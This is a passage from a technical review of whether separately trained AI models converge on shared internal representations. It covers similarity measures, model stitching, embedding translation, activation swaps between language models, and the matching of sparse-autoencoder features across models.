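The original Wikipedia test pairs pictures and captions one to one. Most pictures could have many captions, and a caption such as "Town hall" fits thousands of pictures. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of removing this restriction, using photographs with 11 machine-written captions each and captions with 12 generated images each. The score at k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions, and from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images. It also fell on real Wikipedia data with up to five captions per picture or five pictures per caption.

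This decline mostly reflects a weakness of the neighbour score rather than a lack of convergence. When a photograph has 11 captions, each caption's nearest neighbours are likely to be the other ten. The image model has only one vector for that photograph, so its neighbours have to be other photographs, and the two lists differ even if the models arrange the photographs identically. CKA and RSA, calculated from the same representations, barely changed. CKA stayed between 0.63 and 0.66 as the number of images per caption grew. The team therefore treats the decline as a limitation of the method.

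### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues had predicted that as language models improved, they would become more similar to image models. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 items with 55 language models, 19 that Huh and colleagues had used and 36 others, most of them newer. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a straight line relating the 19 models' scores to their similarity to the image model DINOv2, then used the line to predict how similar the other 36 would be to DINOv2.

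The table gives the fit of each line as R², averaged over four sizes of DINOv2. An R² of 1 means the line predicts perfectly, 0 means it does no better than predicting the average score for every model, and a negative value means it does worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R², original 19 models | R², other 36 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wikitext | Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
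| ARC | School science | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logic | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues on HellaSwag and Wikitext, which are close to what language models learn in their basic training. It doesn't continue on the other four tests, where models that beat the best of the original 19 were no more similar to DINOv2.

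Even the partial continuation depends on how the models are grouped and how similarity is measured. When the team analysed base models, which have had only their initial training, separately from models trained further for conversation or reasoning, R² was negative for both groups on all six benchmarks. It was also negative on all six when the team used calibrated CKA or RSA instead of the neighbour score.

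A model can move off the line even if its similarity to DINOv2 stays the same. For example, adding a lot of mathematics to the training data may sharply raise a model's GSM8K score while barely changing its representations of Wikipedia captions. The line for GSM8K was also a poor fit to begin with. The results therefore show that reasoning benchmarks no longer predict similarity to image models, but they are weaker evidence that similarity has stopped rising with model size. Testing that would require comparing small and large models from the same recent families.

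The test is also limited because it used only one kind of image model, DINOv2. If the image model is the limiting factor, better language models can't raise the score much. The scores levelled off against all four sizes of DINOv2, but nobody in this study improved the text and image models together. DINOv2 does leave some room for higher scores, since LeCun's small text model scored higher against it than far larger language models did. The 36 additional models all have public weights, and none was released after 2025, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

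### What text and image models share

Koepke and colleagues found neighbour scores of 0.48 to 0.68 between pairs of image models, in a collection with about as few close matches as the Wikipedia one. The original high score of 0.16 is at most a third of these, so noise in the ranking of neighbours can't explain most of the shortfall.

For a more detailed comparison, the team used photographs from ImageNet, which are sorted into 1,000 classes, and had Gemini describe each one at several lengths. They then compared 12 language models with the image model DINOv2 and reported the results as a share of the "ceiling", the score two image models get when compared with each other. Text-image scores reached 83 to 92% of the ceiling on CKA but only 51 to 58% on RSA.

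The two measures give different scores because CKA emphasizes the few directions of largest variation, while rank-based RSA gives every pair of photographs equal weight. To find out where the models agreed, the team reduced each model's representations to their largest principal components, then gradually added the rest back. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the RSA score peaked at 0.75 with only three components and fell to 0.55 with all of them. CKA fell by just 0.01, because the top three components carried 80% of its weight. RSA peaked at three components in 23 of 24 tests with the 12 language models.

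The remaining components carry real structure. Including them lowered RSA by at most 0.02 in pairs of the same modality, so two image models represent them similarly, as do two language models. Distances computed from a model's top three components also correlated only about 0.7 with distances computed from all of its components. A text model and an image model therefore share a few broad dimensions, but each has much more structure that the other arranges differently.

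Longer captions don't seem to close the gap. They raised scores up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, but the scores then levelled off well below the ceiling. On the Wikipedia pictures, new captions of increasing length raised the text-image RSA score from 0.48 to 0.64, while pairs of language models scored between 0.92 and 0.99. If missing information were the only problem, a thorough description should have brought the two much closer.

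Koepke and colleagues offer an alternative to Plato's cave, based on the work of the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular organism perceives it. In the same wood, a tick perceives mainly differences in temperature, while a bat perceives mainly echoes. On this view, the worlds of text models and image models overlap but differ in detail. Both include lighthouses, but an image model may group them by shape and light, while a text model may group them by history and place. Larger models could represent their own worlds better without their representations becoming more alike.

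The evidence that models agree broadly but differ in detail is good, at least for today's models. But the ceiling may make the differences look larger than they are, because it comes from comparing two image models that receive the same photograph, or two language models that receive the same caption word for word. A text model and an image model never receive the same input. A fairer comparison would use two language models given captions of the same photograph by different writers, and they would probably also agree less.

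Text and image models also agree on some detail within categories and disagree somewhat about the categories themselves. Within single ImageNet classes, the text-image RSA score reached 77 to 85% of the ceiling, compared with 51 to 58% for all the photographs together. Most pairs in the full set come from different classes, so much of the disagreement must concern how individual photographs in different classes relate. For example, the models may agree that lighthouses are more like churches than like dogs, but disagree about which lighthouse is most like which church. When the team averaged each class into one point, the score was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models, so some disagreement remains even about how whole classes relate.

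### Language models compared with one another

For the two companies with separate language models, the similarity between language models matters more than the text-image results, and its scores are much higher. Koepke and colleagues compared six language models from different families on the ImageNet descriptions. Within a class, such as descriptions of fifty different lighthouses, the models ranked the distances between items in almost the same order, with RSA scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Text and image models agree less well on these same fine distinctions.

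The scores depend partly on the text. With the original short Wikipedia captions, one pair of models from different families scored only 0.75. Long descriptions may also make agreement easier. The team averaged each model's vectors over all the words, so two descriptions that share many words could end up close together in almost any language model. Comparing each model with a simple count of how often each word appears would show how much of the agreement goes beyond shared words.

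Other studies have found similarity between language models, though not always as much. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations* (2025) covers 24 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Layers from different models had more neighbours in common when they were at about the same relative depth, such as halfway through each model. This pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) reports strong similarity between language models despite a fourfold difference in size. An earlier comparison of models with 7 billion parameters, *Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* by Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, found that some differed substantially from others.

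In *J-space, open models*, Elie Bakouch measured something closer to the effect of a steering direction. His experiments build on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of the concepts a language model is ready to put into words. For each of 4,096 common tokens, the method finds the direction at a given layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token. Bakouch then used CKA to compare the sets of directions from two models. Different models at the same relative depth scored about 0.5 to 0.7, while two independent measurements of the same model scored about 0.997.

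So the differences between models aren't just measurement error. In the middle layers, each set of directions had an effective dimension of roughly 200 to 600, so by the earlier formula, the CKA expected by chance is about 0.05 to 0.15. A score of 0.6 is well above that, so the similarity is real too, but a direction in one model could easily have no good counterpart in another. These numbers call for some caution because Bakouch let an AI agent run the experiments almost by itself, says he isn't an expert in the field, and describes nearly everything on the page as "vibe coded".

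These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.94 to 0.98 above. RSA and CKA weight the data differently, and the ImageNet test compares representations of texts, while Bakouch's compares directions that affect the output. The ImageNet test is more relevant to whether a probe will carry over, and Bakouch's to whether a steering direction will.

It is much less clear whether language models become more similar as they grow. Similarity was widespread among the 24 models compared, which covered a large range of sizes, and the comparison across a fourfold gap in size shows that a small model can resemble a larger one. But neither finding shows that two large models are more alike than two small ones. Scores that are already 0.94 or more also have little room to rise.

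The clearest recent sign that size matters comes from models' outputs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) describes models that differed only in their random starting point. The larger models' predictions grew apart for a period, then became more alike again late in training. This happened faster as size increased, and it never happened in the smallest models. Agreement came sooner and more reliably for common words and for words such as "the" and "of" than for rare words and words with more specific meanings. This fits the argument that scale brings models closer to a shared optimum. But the result covers only predictions, not internal representations, and two companies' models differ in more than their random starting points.

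The evidence that language models are alike is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they become more alike with size. This is fairly good news for the team with a year of findings about one model, because increasing similarity would matter mainly for the next, larger models.

Image models, too, often agree closely, but in Hebart's study neither size nor performance explained which dimensions recur across models. The recurring dimensions depend more on the concepts in a picture than those specific to one model do. This would fit with models agreeing more on what a picture shows than on its other properties.

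### Video, sound and the effects of actions

Koepke and colleagues repeated their test with language models and models of video or sound, using up to 100,000 items. The results resembled those for images. The score fell as the dataset grew if the number of neighbours stayed fixed, but held steady if that number grew too. Stronger language models were slightly more similar to the video model, but no more similar to the sound model. The captions for the sounds were very short, which may have hidden a trend.

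In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. They trained several on simulated tasks such as moving through a maze, pushing an object and handling rope. In each world model, an existing image network with fixed weights turned each frame into vectors, and a transformer learned to predict the next frame's vectors from earlier frames and actions. The image networks differed, but the transformers all had the same design. The team used the neighbour score to compare each transformer with the same reference, the transformer built on a small DINOv2 model.

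On most tasks, world models built on two other image transformers, SigLIP and MAE, became more like the reference over ten passes through the training data. The one built on a ResNet stayed different. Early in training, the world models' predictors were usually less alike than the image networks that fed them. They later became more alike without generally becoming more like their own image networks, so similarity between the image networks doesn't fully explain the rise. A small trained network could also connect layers from several pairs of good models with little loss in planning performance.

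These results support convergence over training rather than with size, and similarity didn't keep rising steadily when training went on for up to 50 passes. The team attributes the ResNet version's different result to its architecture, but that version also performed worst on four of the five tasks, so weak competence could explain the result too. One ResNet isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

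### Models of brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Researchers now train large networks on these recordings much as they train language models on text. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 such models from five families, using recordings of six people watching three hours of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*.

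They measured each model's quality by how well a linear predictor could recover standard features of the EEG signal from its representations. Within each family, models that did better on this test were more similar to models from other families, on both the neighbour score and CKA. The number of parameters didn't consistently predict similarity, so quality mattered more than size here, although the two usually rise together in language models.

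Chance is harder to estimate for recordings than for separate pictures. Brain activity resembles activity a few seconds later, and successive scenes of a television programme resemble each other, so two unrelated models can both represent neighbouring moments as similar. Shuffling the moments would destroy this pattern and set the chance level too low, so the team instead shifted one recording in time relative to the other. This made a large difference in some comparisons. In one model family, the raw neighbour score against DINOv2 rose with model size, but the score for the shifted recordings rose about as fast.

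After this correction, better EEG models were more similar to language models on CKA but not consistently on the neighbour score, and the link with image and video models was weaker. Gröger and colleagues found roughly the reverse for text and images, where the trend was clearer on the neighbour score. *The Platonic Universe* also found a trend on the neighbour score but not on CKA. Its astronomy models had higher neighbour scores when they better predicted physical properties such as a galaxy's mass, even when comparing models given images with models given spectra. Waehner and colleagues suggest that low-level features of the signal may determine which EEG moments are neighbours, while CKA picks up weaker similarities in meaning across the whole recording. They didn't test this, and the reversal may not hold in other recordings, since the study covered 14 models, six viewers and one television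 series.

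## Using one model's internal states in another

Similarity scores compare how two models arrange the same items, but they don't show whether either model could use the other's representations. A more direct test is to put an internal state from one model into another and check whether the second model can use it. Two models' states are interchangeable if a state from one serves the same function in the other after a simple transformation, such as a rotation. A team that has spent a year studying one company's language model would learn more from this test than from a similarity score, because its tools also have to work inside the second model.

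Neither result implies the other. A score can stay high when a representation has lost something useful, as CKA did in the BERT experiment. It can also be low when two representations differ only by a simple rescaling. In the five-word example, models A and C have a CKA of only 0.52, but dividing C's vertical coordinates by six gives A's exactly. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) notes that the usual scores can miss changes that badly damage a network's performance and react to changes that don't affect it. The two results are still somewhat connected, since *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that similarity between two models' kernels can put a limit on the error after joining them.

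### Model stitching

The best-known version of the test is model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015. The donor supplies the early layers and the recipient supplies the late ones:

stitched output = recipient's late layers (T (donor's early layers (x)))

Researchers train only the joining layer, T, which is usually an affine map. They then compare the stitched network's accuracy with that of the recipient. Bansal and colleagues used this method to argue for the Anna Karenina scenario, in which all successful networks are much alike.

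Much depends on what T is trained to match. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, distinguish three possible targets: the correct labels, the recipient's usual outputs, and the recipient's usual states at the join. They consider the first two too forgiving, because T may produce the right outputs by exploiting a quirk of the recipient. Matching the states can be too strict, because it penalises T for differences that have no effect on the recipient's later layers.

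### Stitching networks that have nothing in common

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) found in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that stitching can succeed between networks that represent quite different things. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a fixed colour for each digit. One network had learned to classify such pictures by colour and another by shape. Stitching the colour network into the shape network worked at every layer they tried, and gave higher accuracy than the shape network had alone.

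Smith and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that the colour network was passing on information about shapes that it didn't use itself. They trained a donor on plain patches of colour and a recipient on grey digits, then trained and tested T on the colour patches. The stitched network scored 100%, compared with the recipient's 99% on digits. The method also worked when they replaced the donor with random numbers, choosing a random vector for each of the ten classes and adding noise to it.

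Harder tasks gave similar results. A recipient trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet had under 5% accuracy on clusters of random noise when they entered before the first or second block of layers, but 97% before the third block and 100% from the fourth onwards. Its accuracy on real photographs was 76%. Stitching an image classifier into a network that recognises birdsong also worked, but only immediately before the final layer.

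This probably happens because T only has to move clusters around. If a donor sorts its inputs into ten tight clusters in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a linear map can send those clusters to almost any ten places, including the ones the recipient associates with the ten labels. Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. T learned this too, especially in the later layers. Accuracy fell when the team made the random clusters overlap by adding more noise. The same flexibility might explain why Hernandez and colleagues could stitch together layers from very different depths.

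This seriously weakens the case from stitching for the Anna Karenina scenario. Bansal and colleagues had checked that early layers from an untrained network did badly, but that check doesn't rule out this explanation, because an untrained network doesn't sort its inputs into clean clusters. However, the objection applies mainly when researchers train the map on labels for a task with few possible answers. It is much weaker when they fit the map without labels and the recipient has to produce one particular answer out of thousands.

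Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a stricter form of stitching. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until the donor's state at the join is almost the same as for the real picture. The recipient may still respond to the two pictures very differently. They then train T on the resulting pictures, using the recipient's own responses as the target, and test it on real ones. If the donor relies on colour and the recipient on shape, the resulting pictures would have the right colours but no recognisable digit, so the recipient's responses to them would be poor training targets for T. The method exposed mismatches of this kind that ordinary stitching had missed. It also showed that ordinary image classifiers and classifiers trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs are less alike than earlier stitching studies had suggested.

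### Coordinates made from anchors

Relative representations avoid the need to train a joining layer. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, pick a fixed set of items, called anchors, and describe every other item by how similar it is to each of them:

r(x) = (sim(x, a₁), sim(x, a₂), …, sim(x, aₘ))

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so rotating or evenly rescaling a model's space doesn't change r. With "dog" and "wolf" as anchors in the five-word example, "car" becomes (1, 0.45) in both models A and B, although its raw coordinates are (5, 0) in one and (0, 5) in the other. In model C, "car" becomes (1, 0.08) because stretching the vertical axis changes the angles.

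Moschella and colleagues tested this with about 20,000 words and 300 random anchors on Word2Vec and FastText, two older sets of word vectors trained on different data. Before the conversion, the two vectors for the same word had an average cosine of 0.01, no better than unrelated directions. Afterwards the average was 0.86, and a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself. Judging by the overlap scores, though, the two sets shared only about five or six of each word's ten nearest neighbours.

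If two models give an item nearly the same relative representation, a classifier trained on one model's relative representations should work on the other's without further training. Moschella and colleagues showed that this can work for images and text, but the basic method often fails on transformers. One reason is that cosines ignore the length of a vector. In model A, "dog", "cat", "car" and "bus" lie in the same direction from the origin, so they all get the same relative representation. Subtracting the average first would separate them, though "car" and "bus" would remain close. Random anchors can also be redundant or leave parts of the space uncovered.

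In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) changed both the anchors and the similarity measure. Their anchors are weighted averages of many items, with weights learned so that the anchors cover the space well. They also rescale each model's space so that it varies equally in every direction, and use inner products instead of cosines. In one test, they applied product-review classifiers trained on English, German, Spanish or Chinese language models to a French model's representations. The original method scored between 67 and 69 out of 100, where guessing would give about 50. The new one scored about 92, compared with 94 for a classifier trained directly on the French model.

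These results support reusing a classifier in another model, but they are weaker evidence that the models have the same geometry. The rescaling removes differences in how far each space stretches in each direction, so it would make models A and C look identical.

### Translating without paired examples

All the methods so far need some items that both models have processed, but vec2vec, introduced in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does not. It learns to translate between text-embedding models from two sets of vectors, one from each model, computed from different texts, so it has no matched pairs to learn from.

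In vec2vec, an input network for each embedding model converts its vectors into a shared space, and an output network converts them back. To translate, the system uses the first model's input network and the second model's output network. It trains these networks on four requirements:

- Translated vectors should look like real ones. Separate networks, called discriminators, learn to spot translations, and the translator learns to fool them. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space.
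- A vector sent into the shared space and back to its own model should return unchanged.
- So should a vector translated into the other model's space and then back again.
- Translation should preserve the inner product between any two texts.

Under the first requirement alone, a translator could send texts about football to the region for cooking and vice versa, as long as the translated cloud had the right overall shape. It could even undo the swap when translating back. The last requirement makes such a swap much harder, because football and cooking would need to have the same relations to every other subject. So the method relies on the two models having similar geometry, and on that geometry being irregular enough that only one match fits well.

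Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on a million texts for each model, then tested it on new ones. For models built on different base networks, the translated vector's closest match among 8,192 candidates was the right text 82 to 100% of the time. Three of the five main models were built on BERT, and their vectors already matched almost perfectly without translation. Removing either the inner-product loss or the round-trip loss cut accuracy between one pair of models from 91% to zero. The translations also pose a security risk, because for some pairs of models the team could extract information about as many as 80% of a set of company emails from the translated vectors alone.

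But the method was unreliable. With unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs reached 80% accuracy, and the reported figures come from the best of several attempts. Accuracy also fell sharply on medical records, to between 1 and 60% for models with different base networks. A translator that had captured a shared geometry should lose less accuracy when the subject changes.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) replaced the whole system with an almost pure rotation. The method first groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two models' tables of similarities agree best. It repeats this search 30 times because any single attempt may be wrong. The matched cluster centres then serve as anchors for relative representations, which give a rough match for every text. The method computes the best rotation from these matches, applies it, finds better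 matches, and repeats. It needed 60,000 texts and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec. Accuracy was between 96 and 100% for every pair.

A rotation can't reshape one set of vectors to fit another, so its success here is stronger evidence of shared geometry than vec2vec's own results. The match is still far from exact. After subtracting the average vector, Dar found a cosine of only 0.49 to 0.71 between translated and true vectors. This is enough to pick out the right text among thousands, because the vectors for the wrong texts are much further away, but a later layer might need more precision.

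Both studies compare text with text, and mostly use models of 110 to 280 million parameters. Embedding models also learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, so their training pushes them towards the same distances between texts. A language model's middle layers aren't directly trained to do this, and later layers have to use their outputs.

### Plato's Key

In November 2026, *Plato's Key*, by Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford University, tested whether an ordinary language model can recall a fact using another model's representation of the subject. Given the text "The capital of Germany is", the model receiving the representation (the recipient) normally continues with "Berlin". The team ran the other model (the donor) on a text about France and mapped its internal state at the word "France" into the recipient's space. They then replaced the recipient's state at "Germany"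 with the mapped state. The swap succeeded if the recipient now answered "Paris".

The experiment relies on a common account of how language models recall facts. In this account, the early and middle layers build a representation of the subject at its last token, and later layers use it as a key to look up the answer, or value, in the model's weights. The team transferred only the key, so the recipient's own later layers had to find the answer.

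The map subtracts the donor's average state, rotates, rescales, and adds the recipient's average:

mapped state = μ_B + s R (z − μ_A)

Here z is the donor's state, μ_A and μ_B are the two averages, R is a rotation, and s is a single number that scales the mapped states to the same overall spread as the recipient's own. A standard formula computes R directly from the states of fewer than 5,000 subjects, without gradual training or using the recipient's answers as a target. If the models differ in width, R must also drop or add dimensions. The team chose the best layers on a second set of subjects and measured success on a third.

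The experiment covered 20 pairings of 12 models, which came from eight families and had between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters. The 8,800 facts covered 16 relations, such as capitals and authors, and each pairing used only facts that both models could recall. In the median pairing, 41% of swaps produced the donor's answer, and the range across pairings was 34 to 46%. With random or shuffled rotations, the rate never exceeded 2.2%.

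Swapping in the recipient's own state for "France" changed the answer to "Paris" only 55% of the time. The donor's state succeeded 41% of the time, or about three-quarters as often. Much of the donor's failure rate therefore comes from the swap itself, which changes one token at one layer and leaves the representation of the rest of the text intact.

More flexible maps rarely helped. A small neural network trained to do the mapping was significantly better than the rotation in one pairing and significantly worse in 11. Ridge regression, a common way to fit a linear map, had the same counts. So the result doesn't depend on using a powerful map, which was the problem with stitching.

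Using two rotations to map a state from model A to B and then from B to C kept a median of 99% of the success of mapping it directly from A to C. If each rotation fitted only the peculiarities of one pair of models, errors should have built up along the chain. A rotation between only 256 principal components of each model kept 74% of the full rotation's success. Most of what the recipient models needed to identify a subject was therefore in a small part of the space, but the remaining dimensions mattered too.

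Some facts are what the team calls dark memories, which a model stores but fails to recall. Swapping in a donor model's state recovered 18% of them, while control methods recovered 1.1% or less, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato's Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). This suggests that a model sometimes stores a fact but represents the subject in a way that doesn't retrieve it. Alternatively, the donor's state might already contain the answer. Testing facts that only the donor could have learned, such as invented ones, would help tell these explanations apart, because the recipient would have no stored fact to retrieve.

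Plato's Key is the best evidence so far that separately trained language models can use each other's states, but it covers only factual recall. A representation of "France" may be good enough to retrieve Paris but still lack other information that the recipient model normally represents at that word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that the representations of language and vision models also approximately match after a rotation, but this doesn't by itself show that either model could use the other's states.

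### Whether larger models do better

If models converged with size, swaps between larger models should succeed more often. The results for individual pairings in Plato's Key show no such trend. Pairings that include the largest model, Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, scored 35, 39 and 45%, while those with the smallest, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion, scored 38, 39 and 43%.

The direction of transfer seems to matter more. The team tested four pairs of models from the same family in both directions, and transfer into the larger model worked better in every pair. The figures in brackets are for the recipient model's own states.

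| Models | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 and 7 billion | 43% (65%) | 39% (63%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 and 14 billion | 45% (65%) | 37% (56%) |
| Llama 3, 3 and 8 billion | 45% (53%) | 43% (46%) |
| Gemma 2, 9 and 27 billion | 45% (51%) | 39% (53%) |

Some of this difference comes from the models receiving the states. Larger models usually responded better to their own states too, and in the Llama pair the larger-to-smaller swap was closer to its benchmark than the reverse swap was. Four pairs are also too few to establish a rule.

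This is a weak test of convergence because every pairing includes a model with 9 billion parameters or fewer. A proper test would compare pairs of small models with pairs of large ones on the same facts. The results are more encouraging for someone who wants to move between companies' models, since the 11 pairings between families had a median of 40%, slightly below the 43% for the nine pairings within a family.

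### Swaps between different architectures

A smaller study, first released in August 2026, had less success. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The first three process each word using only the words before it, as most current language models do, while FLAN-T5's encoder also uses the words after it.

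In the middle layers, CKA among the first three models was between 0.16 and 0.42, but none of them scored above 0.11 with FLAN-T5. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that, on this measure, architecture predicts similarity better than company or training data does. The evidence for this is thin because no two of the four models come from the same company and only FLAN-T5 has a different architecture. The neighbour scores for the two groups also overlapped almost completely.

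CKA was also badly distorted. It was about 0.01 for the trained Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 models, but about 0.8 when both had random weights. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this to a few coordinates with very large values, which dominate the score in trained models. The neighbour score was less distorted and was three to six times as high for the trained models as for the untrained ones.

The study then trained a small network to map one model's middle-layer states for a question to another model's. Among the first three models, the mapped state was closest to the target model's state for the right question, out of 20 questions, 45 to 50% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With FLAN-T5 as the target, accuracy was exactly at chance.

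Putting the mapped states into a running model was much harder. A trial succeeded if the recipient then wrote text that resembled the donor's question more than the other 19 questions. Transfers from Qwen2 to Phi-3 succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the state came from the wrong question. No transfers to Mistral succeeded, although the mapped states had matched Mistral's own just as well. Even in successful trials, the text was only loosely related to the question. For example, after receiving the state for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3 wrote about the area of a triangle.

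So a mapped state can be close to the right one and still fail to work. But the failure probably has more to do with this experiment than with Mistral, since a Mistral-7B model used Llama's states in 34% of swaps in Plato's Key. In those swaps, the state only had to identify a subject, and the surrounding text still determined what the recipient should say about it. In this experiment, one state had to carry a whole question into a prompt containing only the word "Answer" and a colon. The August study also used a more flexible map and always swapped at a middle layer, without searching for the best one.

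### What a swap experiment has to control for

The failures above suggest what to check before treating a successful swap as evidence of a shared representation:

- Swap in the recipient's own state for the same item. Without the 55% benchmark in Plato's Key, a success rate of 41% would look like a failure more often than not.
- Repeat the swap with a random rotation, and with a map fitted to wrongly paired items. These show how often the recipient produces the right answer by accident.
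- Use the correct map with a state from the wrong item. If the output changes in the same way, the swap has merely disturbed the recipient.
- Replace the donor with an untrained network, and then with clustered noise. If either works, the map is probably supplying the answer itself.
- Fit the map, choose the layers and measure success on three separate sets of items. Different facts about France should all go into the same set, or the map could succeed by memorising France.
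- Ask the recipient for something else about the same item. A state for "France" that yields "Paris" should also yield "French" when the text asks for the language.

The last check matters most for transferring a probe or a steering direction between models, because these tools may depend on parts of the representation that aren't used in answering a single question.

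## Whether models learn the same features

Much of the work on language models' internals is about features, such as a direction for French text or for flattery. A team that has catalogued one model's features may want to know whether the next model has the same ones. A high similarity score between the two models isn't enough to tell, because the score compares how the models arrange whole inputs, and the same arrangement can be divided into parts in several equally good ways.

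Suppose a model represents six colours as evenly spaced points around a circle. The directions for red, green and blue, which a screen uses to make its colours, would work as features, since yellow is exactly red plus green. The directions for cyan, magenta and yellow, which a printer uses, would work just as well.

| Colour | Coordinates | With the screen's axes | With the printer's axes |
|---|---|---|---|
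| Red | (1, 0) | red | magenta + yellow |
| Yellow | (0.5, 0.87) | red + green | yellow |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | green | yellow + cyan |
| Cyan | (−1, 0) | green + blue | cyan |
| Blue | (−0.5, −0.87) | blue | cyan + magenta |
| Magenta | (0.5, −0.87) | blue + red | magenta |

Both sets of axes reproduce every colour exactly, and both need one feature for three of the colours and two for the rest. But the closest directions from the two sets are 60 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.5). Two networks with this hexagon would get a perfect score on every similarity measure, yet a researcher who found the screen's axes in one and the printer's axes in the other would conclude that they had no features in common. One set can still suit the data better. If yellow, cyan and magenta were rare, the screen's axes would describe a typical input with fewer features than the printer's.

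### Matching single neurons

The simplest place to look for a feature is in a single neuron, and Li, Yosinski and colleagues did this with image classifiers in 2015. In 2023, Amil Dravid, Alexei Efros and colleagues found neurons they could match across several vision models and named them "Rosetta neurons".

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. They correlated the activity of every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. Only 1 to 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that neurons in the other copies consistently responded to the same inputs. Some of these had recognisable functions, such as making the next-token prediction more or less certain. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons became more common during training, especially in deeper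 layers. Switching them off changed the models' predictions, while switching off other neurons had very little effect.

The models may have more in common than a share of 1 to 5% suggests, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things and a network can spread one feature over many neurons. To compare features, researchers therefore need a way to find directions that don't line up with single neurons.

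### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a representation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder computes how active each feature is, and a decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here z has one number for each feature, and each column of W_dec is a feature's direction. The function σ enforces sparsity. In older designs it only sets negative numbers to zero, and the loss includes a penalty on the size of z. In the newer TopK design it keeps the k largest activations and sets all the others to zero, which makes the penalty unnecessary. Training minimises

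loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sparsity penalty on z)

where α controls the strength of the penalty. The dictionary is usually much larger than the layer. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, for instance, trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on layers of width 512, and let only 32 features be active at a time. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it most.

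The loss is low for any dictionary that rebuilds the representations from few parts, whether or not those parts are the features the model uses. In the colour example, if all six colours are equally common, turning the hexagon by 60 degrees leaves the same set of points but changes the screen's axes into the printer's. The two dictionaries therefore have exactly the same loss, and which one training finds depends on the random start. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, points out that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

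### Matching features between models

Researchers match features between models by co-activation. They run both models on the same text, record how active each feature is at each token, and pair every feature in one model with the feature in the other whose activity correlates with it most strongly. If each model has a feature that is active on the names of months and little else, this method will pair the two. Within one model, researchers can match features by the cosine similarity of their directions, but this doesn't work between models because their coordinates don't correspond.

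Lan and colleagues matched features this way and then tested whether the paired features had similar arrangements. They treated each feature's direction as a point and compared the two clouds of points using RSA and SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation that first discards directions with little variation. For middle layers of the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, though random pairings gave almost zero.

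The two results are consistent if the feature directions in one model are roughly a stretched and sheared version of those in the other, because SVCCA ignores such distortions and RSA doesn't. Features for particular subjects sometimes matched well too. In two small Pythia models, the features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. In two Gemma models, though, the features for countries did not match significantly better than chance.

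These scores describe only a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs with no top token in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of pairs, but it left only 7% for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which had an SVCCA of 0.3. Each comparison also used models from the same family, because the method requires both models to split text into the same tokens. So the study shows that related models share a core of features in a loosely similar arrangement, but not whether the discarded features are missing from the other model or only from its dictionary.

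### One dictionary for several models

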